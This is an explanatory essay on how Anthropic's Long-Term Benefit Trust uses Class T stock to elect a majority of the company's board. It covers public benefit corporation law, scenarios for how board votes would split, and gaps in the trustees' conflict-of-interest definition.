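# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: an overseer without a financial stake

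## What the trust is and why Anthropic created it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees that elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The trustees own none of Anthropic's equity and do not sit on its board. Their power comes from Class T stock, a special class that carries votes for directors but no claim on dividends, sale proceeds or growth in the company's value. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" and lists their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

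Anthropic created the trust because it expected its decisions to affect many people who would never own its stock, and it doubted that a board answerable only to investors would give enough weight to their interests.

### Votes and money in a company

Stockholders own a corporation but make few of its decisions. They elect the directors, can remove them, and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. The board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Managers under the chief executive hire the staff and run the business from day to day. A stockholder who dislikes a product launch cannot stop it, but can vote for different directors, sell their shares, or in some cases sue.

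In the September 2023 post that introduced the trust, Anthropic described three incentives for directors to serve stockholders' financial interests under this default. Stockholders elect directors and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, so directors do well when stockholders do.

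An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a portion of whatever the company earns or sells for. The usual argument for keeping the two together is that people who lose money when a company does badly have a reason to vote carefully. But Delaware law, under which Anthropic and most large US companies are incorporated, does not require this. A company's charter, the public document that sets the rights of each class of stock, can create a class with votes but no financial return, or the reverse.

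Anthropic has done both. The public buys Class A stock, which has one vote per share and full economic rights. Class N stock has the same economic rights but, with narrow legal exceptions, no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its holders as mainly strategic business partners. In November 2026 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares. Those shares give them a large financial stake in Anthropic but no say over its board. The trust has a say over the board but no financial stake. Co-founders and employees hold two other classes, Class F and Class E, that also carry votes without economic rights, but the founders and many employees own stock with economic rights as well.

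Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described Class T's financial claim as "very small" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. The 2026 filings put the claim at zero, though the practical difference is probably slight.

### What a public benefit corporation requires

Directors of a conventional Delaware company must seek to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or neighbors only to the extent that doing so serves that goal. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit written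 into the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference between an ordinary corporation and a PBC with Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth. According to Gadinis, turning him down would therefore have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public forum as well as the price.

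No court had ruled on this until July 29, 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower had run short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would let them convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share. Its last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake in the common stock from about a quarter to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and other stockholders sued, saying the committee had not looked hard enough for a better one.

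In a conventional company, a change of control like this triggers Revlon duties, named after a 1986 case, which require directors to seek the best price they can reasonably get. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors with a statutory duty to balance three interests cannot also have a duty to pursue price alone. As the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, Cook dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the committee had ignored the other two interests. He left open whether courts might still apply a modified form of close scrutiny when a PBC changes hands.

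The ruling gives PBC directors broad discretion. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare this to the business judgment rule, under which judges leave ordinary business decisions alone. Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict unless it would also count as one in a conventional company. A director who owns a large amount of Anthropic stock can therefore weigh safety against profit and still be legally disinterested.

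But this room also means that a board could comply whether it gave public safety great weight or very little, as long as its decision was informed. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the people their company affects, or to anyone else, on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering valuation, a 2% holding would have been worth around $30 billion, so going public has made such a suit far easier to bring. About 24,100 shares at the offering price are now enough. The statute also requires a PBC to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders.

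### Why Anthropic wanted more

Anthropic's 2023 post describes the public benefit corporation form mainly as permitting directors to weigh the public interest. The statute requires them to do so, and Anthropic's 2026 filings use the word "required". The company's complaint about the form still holds, because the requirement changes little for directors if only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Stockholders already elect the directors and can remove them.

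Anthropic justified going further by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Examples include factory pollution and the risk that a failing bank poses to the whole financial system. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they stand to lose, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Anthropic argued that the default rules serve outsiders worse as externalities grow, and it thought those of AI might be larger than any before. They could include security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as large gains in health and safety. Other hazardous industries work under laws and norms that took a long time to develop, and Anthropic thought AI had advanced too quickly for them to keep up.

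Anthropic's remedy was to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The board would still run the company, but trustees with no financial stake in it would choose most of the directors, giving those directors a reason to care about something besides the share price.

Anthropic did not expect the trustees to be busy. In its post, it describes safety and commercial success as usually supporting each other, since research on frontier models needs the revenue those models bring in. Morley and colleagues report the same belief among the founders. The trust is meant for extreme cases. Anthropic's example is making sure that management has an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile governments, when it might otherwise put being first to market above everything else. This division of labor is coherent but demanding for the trustees,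 who have to stay well informed during long periods with little to do.

The argument is also incomplete. Externalities are a reason to give people other than investors a say in who runs Anthropic, but they don't explain why those people should be five trustees without a financial stake rather than, for example, a regulator or representatives of the people affected. Having no stake only gives the trustees one less reason to favor stockholders. Any reason to favor the public has to come from their character, their reputations, or the legal terms on which they hold their power.

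### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Anthropic's trust is legally unusual because it is a purpose trust, which means the trustees hold their Class T stock to achieve an aim and nobody is a beneficiary. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people. For example, a parent might leave savings in trust for two children, who could go to court if the trustee squandered the money.

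The trust's aim mirrors Anthropic's own. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects. They therefore have to weigh investors' returns as well as safety.

The trust and a charity both serve a purpose instead of named individuals, but a charity's purpose must be one that the law recognizes as charitable. Looking after the returns of a company's investors would be hard to classify that way. Under Delaware's purpose-trust statute, which Counsel Stack reprints, a trust can be valid for any declared purpose that is possible to achieve, charitable or not.

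The other difference is who makes sure the trustees meet their duties. State attorneys general police charities on the public's behalf. A Delaware purpose trust relies on an "enforcer", a person appointed by the trust's terms or, if they appoint no one, by the Court of Chancery. Anyone asking the court to appoint or remove an enforcer must generally have an interest in the matter beyond that of the general public. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This is odd because it leaves the public unable to hold the trustees to account, and Anthropic created the trust because the public had the same problem with its directors.

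### From committee to listed company

The idea is as old as the company, and the main dates are these:

- **2021.** Seven co-founders start Anthropic. The documents for its first major investment round, the Series A, already provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which is not due to elect a director until 2023.
- **2023.** Anthropic spends the intervening time reworking the legal structure and looking for trustees. At the close of its Series C round it amends its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold.
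- **June 1, 2026.** Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.
- **October 26, 2026.** It files the Form S-1 publicly.
- **November 18, 2026.** It prices its shares at $83, and the regulator declares the registration effective.
- **November 19, 2026.** The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.
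- **November 20, 2026.** The offering closes.

Outsiders had little information about the trust for most of that time. On October 22, four days before the public filing, a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust as opaque and its governing terms as undisclosed.

The day before pricing its IPO, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It settled on 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The banks managing the sale then exercised an option to buy another 147 million. At the closing, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. The Class N sale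 brought the total to $119.5 billion. The shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion.

Nobody has tried this form of company at anything like that size. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny by comparison. Anthropic's size also means more money is at stake when mission and profit conflict. If holding back a risky model took 1% off Anthropic's value, stockholders would lose about $15 billion at the offering price. The trustees would lose no money in that case, nor would they gain any if the model were released and the shares rose.

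Anthropic presents the trustees' lack of a financial stake as the point of the design. In the filing, as Ortutay quotes it, the company wrote that it had tried to minimize the trustees' "exposure to our financial performance" so that they would be independent enough to judge the balance it strikes. Under the ordinary theory of the corporation, directors should have a stake, and companies pay them in stock because people with something to lose are supposed to watch more closely. Can people who neither gain nor lose money by a company's decisions oversee it well?

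## How Class T stock elects a majority of the board

The trustees' power over Anthropic comes from a single share of Class T stock, whose holder elects four of the company's seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in the company's filing, two of which, including Class T, consist of one share each. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Class T has no expiry date, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

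### What the share can and cannot do

Only the trust may hold Class T stock. The trustees fill each of their four board seats by voting this stock for their candidate, and no other stockholder has a vote on those seats. Candidates therefore don't need to win over investors or the founders. One seat may be an exception, since *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it needs an additional approval. Directors elected this way have one vote each, like every other director.

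The trustees can also remove a Class T director by voting the same share. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The founders have the most votes on general matters, but they cannot use them to remove directors the trust has chosen without cause.

A private agreement may have limited this freedom. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found that the charter in force before the listing referred to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust appeared to have joined. Anthropic had not published the agreement, which could have required the trust to elect directors in certain ways. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer apply.

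Class T stock gives the trustees no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, such as a merger, a shareholder proposal or the election of the other three directors. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the total vote on those matters, but it does not let them choose any Class T directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

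Electing a board majority gives the trustees indirect influence over some questions on which Class T has no vote. Delaware law requires a board to approve most mergers before stockholders can vote on them, so four directors who opposed a sale of Anthropic could block it. But if the board approved the sale, the trustees could not then vote it down.

The trust's power to elect a majority of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts it from some of the usual requirements, including the one for an independent nominating and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Anthropic justifies the trust by the trustees' independence, but the trust has also allowed the company to have a less independent committee.

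### Why one share is as good as a thousand

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic carried out a 1-for-1,000 reverse split that replaced the trust's 1,000 Class T shares with one. On the same day it split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026).

These two changes had no effect on the trust's power, because the charter gives the right to elect directors to Class T as a whole, and the trust owns the whole class whether it has one share or 1,000. If Class T voted alongside Class A at one vote per share, the changes would have cut the trust's relative weight by a factor of 10,000.

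The number of shares mattered slightly more to the trust's old financial claim. In 2023, Morley and colleagues called that claim "very small" because the shares were few and their economic rights were limited. If the 1,000 shares had carried full economic rights and been split ten for one like Class A, they would have become 10,000 shares worth $830,000 at the offering price, or about half a millionth of Anthropic's value. The real claim must have been smaller, and the present share carries no financial claim.

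### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic planned to give the trust a board majority in stages. When it created Class T stock in 2023, the board had five seats and the trust could elect one director. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, regardless of how much it raised.

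The deadline for the last step was the charter's "Final Phase-In Date", the earlier of May 24, 2027 and the day eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. A commenter quoted this definition in response to Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a reading of charters obtained from the State of Delaware.

The funding threshold was always likely to be reached before the fixed date in 2027. By November 2024 Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion, according to the same commenter, more than twice the threshold. But the eight months began only when the board determined that the threshold had been met, so the timing depended on a board that the trust did not yet control. The 2027 date limited how long the board could delay.

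Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It wanted time to correct an experimental design. It also thought that a young company often works best with simple governance and few people to satisfy, while a mature company affects more outsiders and needs more checks. Going slowly is sensible as long as the serious decisions come late. If Anthropic had faced a serious decision in the first year or two, the trust would have had only a minority of the board.

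The board has since grown to seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026, about 15 months before the deadline. Four of seven is a slightly smaller share than three of five (57% against 60%), but in both cases the trust's directors outnumber the others by one.

According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement with investors. Three trust-elected directors on a board of five make up only 60%, so even voting together they would have needed the investors' director or one of the founders to join them. The September 2026 charter no longer includes this requirement, though loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gave their director some powers.

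The listing left the trust's four seats unchanged but changed who fills the other three. Before it, common stockholders elected two directors, Daniela Amodei and chief executive Dario Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now elects all three, and the founders can decide that vote with the Class F share if they agree on how to use it. Investors therefore lost the seat that Anthropic had created in 2023 to give them a voice on the board.

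### Notice, information and advice

Besides electing directors, the trustees have some weaker formal powers. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the pre-listing charter: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model, and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

In the older version that Stein-Perlman read, the trust was to get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold but admitted not knowing how much trouble that would cause the company. The listing makes the 50% threshold look even less useful, because all the Class A shares together now carry only 49.9% of the general vote. If the new charter keeps the old test, one buyer could acquire every Class A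 share without the trust being notified, and only a deal that included the founders' Class F share would require notice.

Accounts differ on what the trust can do once it has notice. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz says it can block important decisions, while the 2023 accounts by Anthropic and by Morley and colleagues mention only a right to be told. Both can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the board. After a warning, the trustees can talk to the directors they elected, and those directors can vote against the action. loops presumes that this is the purpose of the notice. But this power would be much weaker than a veto, because the trust could block a decision only if enough directors agreed with it.

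The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse on two grounds: to keep customer information confidential, and to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the trust. The wording of the second ground makes it hard for the company to use. But it's also hard to show the benefit of looking into something before anyone has looked, and the company knows far better than the trustees what there is to find.

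Advice is the least formal of these powers. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it said the trust advises the board and company leaders on how to get the most benefit from advanced AI and reduce its risks. Neither the board nor management has to follow the advice.

The trust's most concrete influence on safety policy again comes from its choice of directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL reported in October 2026 that its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers by elimination that it appointed Liddell too. If so, the trust appointed every member of the committee to the board.

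According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing also expressly denies the trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. Trustees do not approve individual changes to Claude's content filters, for example. In 2023 Anthropic wrote only that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy".

The limit on daily management is easy to accept, since part-time trustees could not run an AI company. The limit on strategy is harder to judge, because decisions such as whether to hold back a dangerous model or how fast to build the next one involve safety as well as strategy. Anthropic created the trust for such decisions, but under the filing the trustees can affect them only by choosing directors and offering advice.

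### What happens when the board splits

Suppose management asks the board to approve the release of a new model. The Class T directors vote against it because they think the safety tests are incomplete. The other directors vote in favor.

On October 7, 2026, when loops described the board, one of the four Class T seats was vacant. (Separately, one of the five trustee seats was also vacant that autumn.) The vote on the release would therefore be 3–3. A tied motion normally fails because it lacks a majority, but the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie with an additional vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a director and, in this example, supported the release, so it would pass 4–3.

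If the trustees had filled the seat and the new director had agreed with the other Class T directors, the release would have failed by four votes to three, and the tie-break would not have been needed.

The result also depends on which side needs the motion to pass. The table adds a second motion, in which the Class T directors propose delaying a release that would otherwise go ahead. Votes in favor are listed first.

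| Motion | Seat vacant, no tie-break | Seat vacant, chief executive breaks the tie | Seat filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release (Class T directors against) | Fails 3–3 | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| Delay a release (Class T directors in favor) | Fails 3–3 | Fails 3–4 | Passes 4–3 |

With a seat vacant, the Class T directors cannot pass anything without another director's vote, whatever the rule on ties, and the tie-break means they cannot block anything either. One vacancy therefore shifts control of the board from the trust's directors to the chief executive and two allies. Only the trustees can fill the seat, but it had been empty since a director resigned in May.

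Even with the vacant seat filled, the Class T directors would lose their majority if one of the four missed the meeting or had to stay out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. The vote would again be 3–3.

The conflict-of-interest exception matters most if the board considers dismissing the chief executive. He could not use his additional, tie-breaking vote to save his own job, but the exception would not take away his ordinary vote. If he cast it and the other two directors supported him, three Class T directors voting to dismiss him would only tie the vote 3–3, and the motion would fail. To pass it, they would need a fourth director to join them or the chief executive to abstain.

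It is unclear whether Anthropic's charter still includes the tie-break after the listing. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed, and a new one has since taken effect. The summary of Class T and Class F rights on the cover of the October prospectus does not mention a tie-break, but this is only weak evidence that the company dropped it, because a cover summary leaves out most of a charter's detail. If the new charter has no tie-break, the first column of results applies during a vacancy, and the Class T directors can still block a release.

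### Electing a director is not directing a vote

Class T directors don't have to vote together or in the way the trustees would want, though these examples assume they do. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever elected them, and a Class T director must balance the same three interests as the other directors. Under Delaware law, directors are also expected to use their own judgment, so one who promised to vote as the trustees instructed would risk breaching their duties.

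The trustees can hold the Class T directors accountable by choosing people whose judgment they respect, sharing their own views with them, and replacing any who disappoint them.

Removing a director may not help the trustees until they elect a replacement. Suppose one of four Class T directors sides with management, so that a release passes by four votes to three. If the trustees removed that director, the next vote would be 3–3, and under the pre-listing charter the chief executive would break the tie. In a dispute over a transfer of control, the trustees might have only the five days between the notice and the deal to elect someone new. Few suitable people could agree to join the board of a company this large, and learn enough to vote on its future, in that time. The threat of removal is therefore much more credible if the trustees have a candidate ready.

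The power to remove directors may become more important once most of the founders have left. KSL reports that after the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. If this includes the Class T directors, trustees who did not remove a director could wait up to three years for the term to end.

The directors' independence from the trustees also protects Anthropic from its overseers. The trustees cannot give the company orders and have to persuade directors, who are legally accountable for their own votes. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share being acquired by someone who does not share its mission. Directors elected by that person would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. However, the law gives directors so much discretion in balancing the three interests that a new holder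 could change the company a great deal just by electing different people.

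## What having no financial stake covers and what it leaves out

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, take no part of its profits, and receive money only for their time and service. Anthropic defined having no financial stake this way in July 2026, when it announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the trust. The definition rules out personal gain from a higher share price, the interest that most worried the company when it designed the trust. But it does not mention jobs that trustees might later take at Anthropic, donations to organizations they run, or friendships with the people they oversee.

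Less than a month later, one of the four trustees named in that announcement took a job as an Anthropic executive.

### How far the definition reaches

Anthropic's earlier descriptions were vaguer. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post that introduced the structure, describes arrangements meant to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) wrote in January that new trustees have "no financial stake" in the company. The July version is more useful because it lists conditions that someone could check. It also calls the trustees independent of management and investors, but supports this only with the same list of financial conditions.

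Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that it intends the trust to operate as a body of financially disinterested trustees. This is a statement of purpose, not a rule a trustee could break. The binding terms are in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the agreement contains a detailed conflict-of-interest rule, it could fill some of the gaps in the short public definition.

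The definition covers what trustees hold but does not mention their spouses or children, which is an obvious gap. If a trustee's husband owned $1 million of Anthropic stock and the couple shared their money, she would have almost the same reason to care about the share price as if she owned the stock herself.

Funds became a harder problem once Anthropic's shares began trading, because index funds buy the shares of most large listed companies. Trustees with ordinary retirement savings may come to own a little of Anthropic without choosing to. If a trustee has $2 million in a fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it, the trustee indirectly owns $40,000 of Anthropic stock and loses $400 when the price falls by 1%. That is too little to influence anyone's safety decisions. A sensible rule would distinguish this from a stake in a small venture capital fund that had put a third of its money into Anthropic.

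Past holdings matter less than current ones. Someone who sold every share before joining the trust gains nothing if the price later rises, although they may still feel grateful to the company for the money they made.

Trustees can also have a financial interest in Anthropic without owning its equity. Rijo reports that Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for renting chips, and that Amazon may own up to 12% of Anthropic. A trustee with a lot of Broadcom or Amazon stock would gain if Anthropic did well. Stock in a rival AI developer could give a trustee an incentive to hold Anthropic back. Google is both a rival and an investor, so it is hard to predict how owning its stock would influence a trustee.

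All of these are variations on owning shares. The table lists equity alongside four other interests that could make a trustee reluctant to challenge the company.

| Interest | How it could influence a trustee | Does the public definition address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The trustee gains when the share price rises | Yes, for the trustee's own holdings |
| Fees | The trustee wants to keep a well-paid position | In part: it permits pay for time and service but not a share of profits |
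| Future employment | The trustee hopes the company will offer a job | No |
| Money for the trustee's organization | The trustee hopes for a donation | No |
| Reputation and friendship | The trustee does not want to embarrass colleagues or admit a mistake | No |

### What trustees earn and who pays them

Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, so it is only a rough guide. The same person said trustees often attend board meetings.

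A fixed fee creates a different incentive from stock. Suppose a trustee earns $300,000 a year, the directors chosen by the trust delay a new model, and the share price falls 10% as a result. The trustee's fee would stay the same, but a trustee with $300,000 of stock would lose $30,000.

But a trustee must keep the position to keep earning the fee. Terms last one year, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for trustees to reevaluate each other frequently. The trustees elect their own members, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider their views. If this applies to renewals as well as to new trustees, Amodei can comment every year on whether each of his overseers should stay. He has no vote, but a trustee who expected to serve for five years at $300,000 a year would have $1.5 million at risk, and at least one trustee has probably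 thought about that.

Not paying trustees would probably be worse. They need to understand a complicated company well enough to judge its directors, and only people with private wealth or a generous employer could do that for free.

The source of the money is less clear. The trust's Class T share pays no dividends, so the trust earns nothing from its main asset. It also has costs besides the trustees' pay, probably including the cost of its administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow job is to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law. Anthropic has not named a payer in its announcements, but the company is the most likely one, since it has agreed to give the trustees any resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose.

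An overseer can take money from the organization it oversees and still be independent if the people it oversees cannot change the amount. Listed US companies pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor and set the fee. The US Constitution forbids Congress from cutting a sitting federal judge's pay. The trust could get similar protection from a budget fixed several years in advance. Without one, the trustees would have to ask Anthropic for more money whenever they wanted, for example, an outside laboratory to check the company's safety tests. They would be most likely to want such a check when they had begun to doubt what management was telling them.

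### A trustee who became an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and planned to leave in July to lead two programs at Stanford University. He was a trustee when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board in April, which gave trust-appointed directors a majority for the first time.

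On August 4 Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had been a trustee for just over six months. The job is to manage Anthropic's relations with the US government and with the countries where it is expanding, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (中财网, 2026). He reports directly to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. As a trustee, Cuéllar had shared the power to choose most of the directors who oversee Amodei's work.

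Weinberg and Pau report that he left the trust in August, so at most three days passed before the announcement of his new job. Either the trust had no waiting period for trustees who join the company, the period was very short, or someone waived it. The move also ended any bar on his owning Anthropic stock, which many employees hold.

There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. The move matters more because later trustees now know that their position can lead to a senior post at one of the world's most valuable companies. Such a post could easily be worth more than many years of trustee fees. A trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who do the hiring, but would still count as financially disinterested under the public definition.

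A rule against trustees later taking jobs at Anthropic would have drawbacks. The trust and Anthropic both look for people with experience in government, law and security, and some candidates might refuse to become trustees if they could never work at the company. A former trustee who became an executive may also explain the trust's concerns to management better than an outsider could.

A one-year waiting period would keep most of these benefits and make the job a much less immediate temptation. It would work best with a rule about the period before a trustee leaves, because the conflict begins with the first conversation about a job. Once talks began, the trustee could tell the other trustees and take no part in the trust's decisions until the talks ended.

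Cuéllar's exit left the trust with only three trustees as Anthropic prepared to go public. Its two empty seats both stayed vacant until October, when the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of them.

### Gifts to organizations that trustees run

Two current trustees lead nonprofits, which usually rely on grants and donations. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Two original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, also led charities during their terms, which ended in January 2026.

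In October Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from the trust. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organizations and may also help people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The exhibits that Rijo lists also include a contract on donation matching and agreements under which Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

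Kahn reports no gift from the fund to an organization that a trustee runs, but the fund was only days old when he wrote. The conflict is only a possibility for now, though a global health charity or a policy think tank is the kind of group that might apply for money from such a fund.

The fund also gives anyone who runs a charity and hopes for a grant some interest in Anthropic's share price, even if they own no shares. Its wealth consists of Anthropic shares, so a 10% rise in the price would give it another $7.5 billion to donate. People who have spent their careers building a charity may also care more about its budget than about their own pay, so a large grant could influence them more than a fee would.

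Banning the fund from supporting any trustee's organization would solve this, but it would hurt the people those organizations serve. For example, the fund could not support a program run by Shah's charity even if it decided that program was the best way to save lives. It seems better to publish every such gift and exclude that trustee from related decisions. Gifts from individual employees are harder to deal with, because many employees own stock and the public would not normally learn where they donate the proceeds.

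### Reputation and friendship

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees itself, after a year of searching and interviews. It looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Few people had that understanding in 2023, and some of them already knew each other. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, where in 2017 they published an influential paper on training AI systems with human feedback.

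Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which should slowly weaken the founders' influence over who joins. But trustees who often sit in on board meetings will get to know Anthropic's leaders while learning much more about the company than outsiders do, and most people find it harder to overrule someone they like. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's leaders warmly when they left, though this is weak evidence because people tend to be generous in farewell announcements.

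Trustees' concern for their reputations can make them either watchful or quiet. If Anthropic caused a disaster, the public would ask what the trustees had been doing, which gives the trustees a strong reason to look for problems early. After a few years, though, criticizing the company in public would also mean admitting that they had chosen the wrong directors.

No rule can remove these pressures, and choosing people with no background in AI would give up the expertise Anthropic wanted. The trust could still avoid electing close friends, relatives or recent colleagues of senior executives.

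### How auditors and judges handle the same problem

The rules for US federal judges cover much more than shares. Judges must withdraw from a case if they, their spouse or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in one of the parties, "however small". Shares held through a mutual fund generally do not count unless the judge helps to manage the fund, which is a sensible answer to the index fund problem. Judges must also withdraw whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, which can happen because of a friendship or talks about a job.

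Even these rules have gaps. Holding an office in a charity does not by itself give a judge a financial interest in the shares the charity owns, so only the catch-all provision would apply.

Auditors have rules on their families' investments, loans from clients, business dealings with clients and fees that depend on an audit's result. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if someone who worked on that company's audit within the previous year has become its chief executive or taken certain senior finance jobs there. Because the penalty falls on the firm, the person's colleagues have a reason to care about the move. A job like Cuéllar's would probably not trigger this rule, because it has little to do with the accounts. But Congress was addressing the same danger, that people will go easy on a company they hope to join.

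Copying these rules in full would not suit a body of five. A court can give a case to another judge, but if the trust had two empty seats and one trustee stood aside, only two people would be left to decide. This is a practical reason to fill empty seats quickly. The trust's small size doesn't explain why Anthropic's public definition leaves out spouses and future jobs, which would be easy to include.

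### When disinterested people elect directors who own stock

The public definition of "financially disinterested" applies only to the trustees. The directors make the company's biggest decisions, and Anthropic has never described the Class T directors as financially disinterested.

Anthropic filed its terms for director pay alongside the prospectus. Large listed companies in the US usually give outside directors much of their pay in stock, and nothing in the idea of the trust prevents Anthropic from doing the same for Class T directors. If it does, they can gain a good deal in a short time. Kahn notes that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and by the November offering the figure was $1.5 trillion. Allowing for the new money the company raised, stock worth $500,000 when a director received it in May would have been worth roughly $700,000 six months later.

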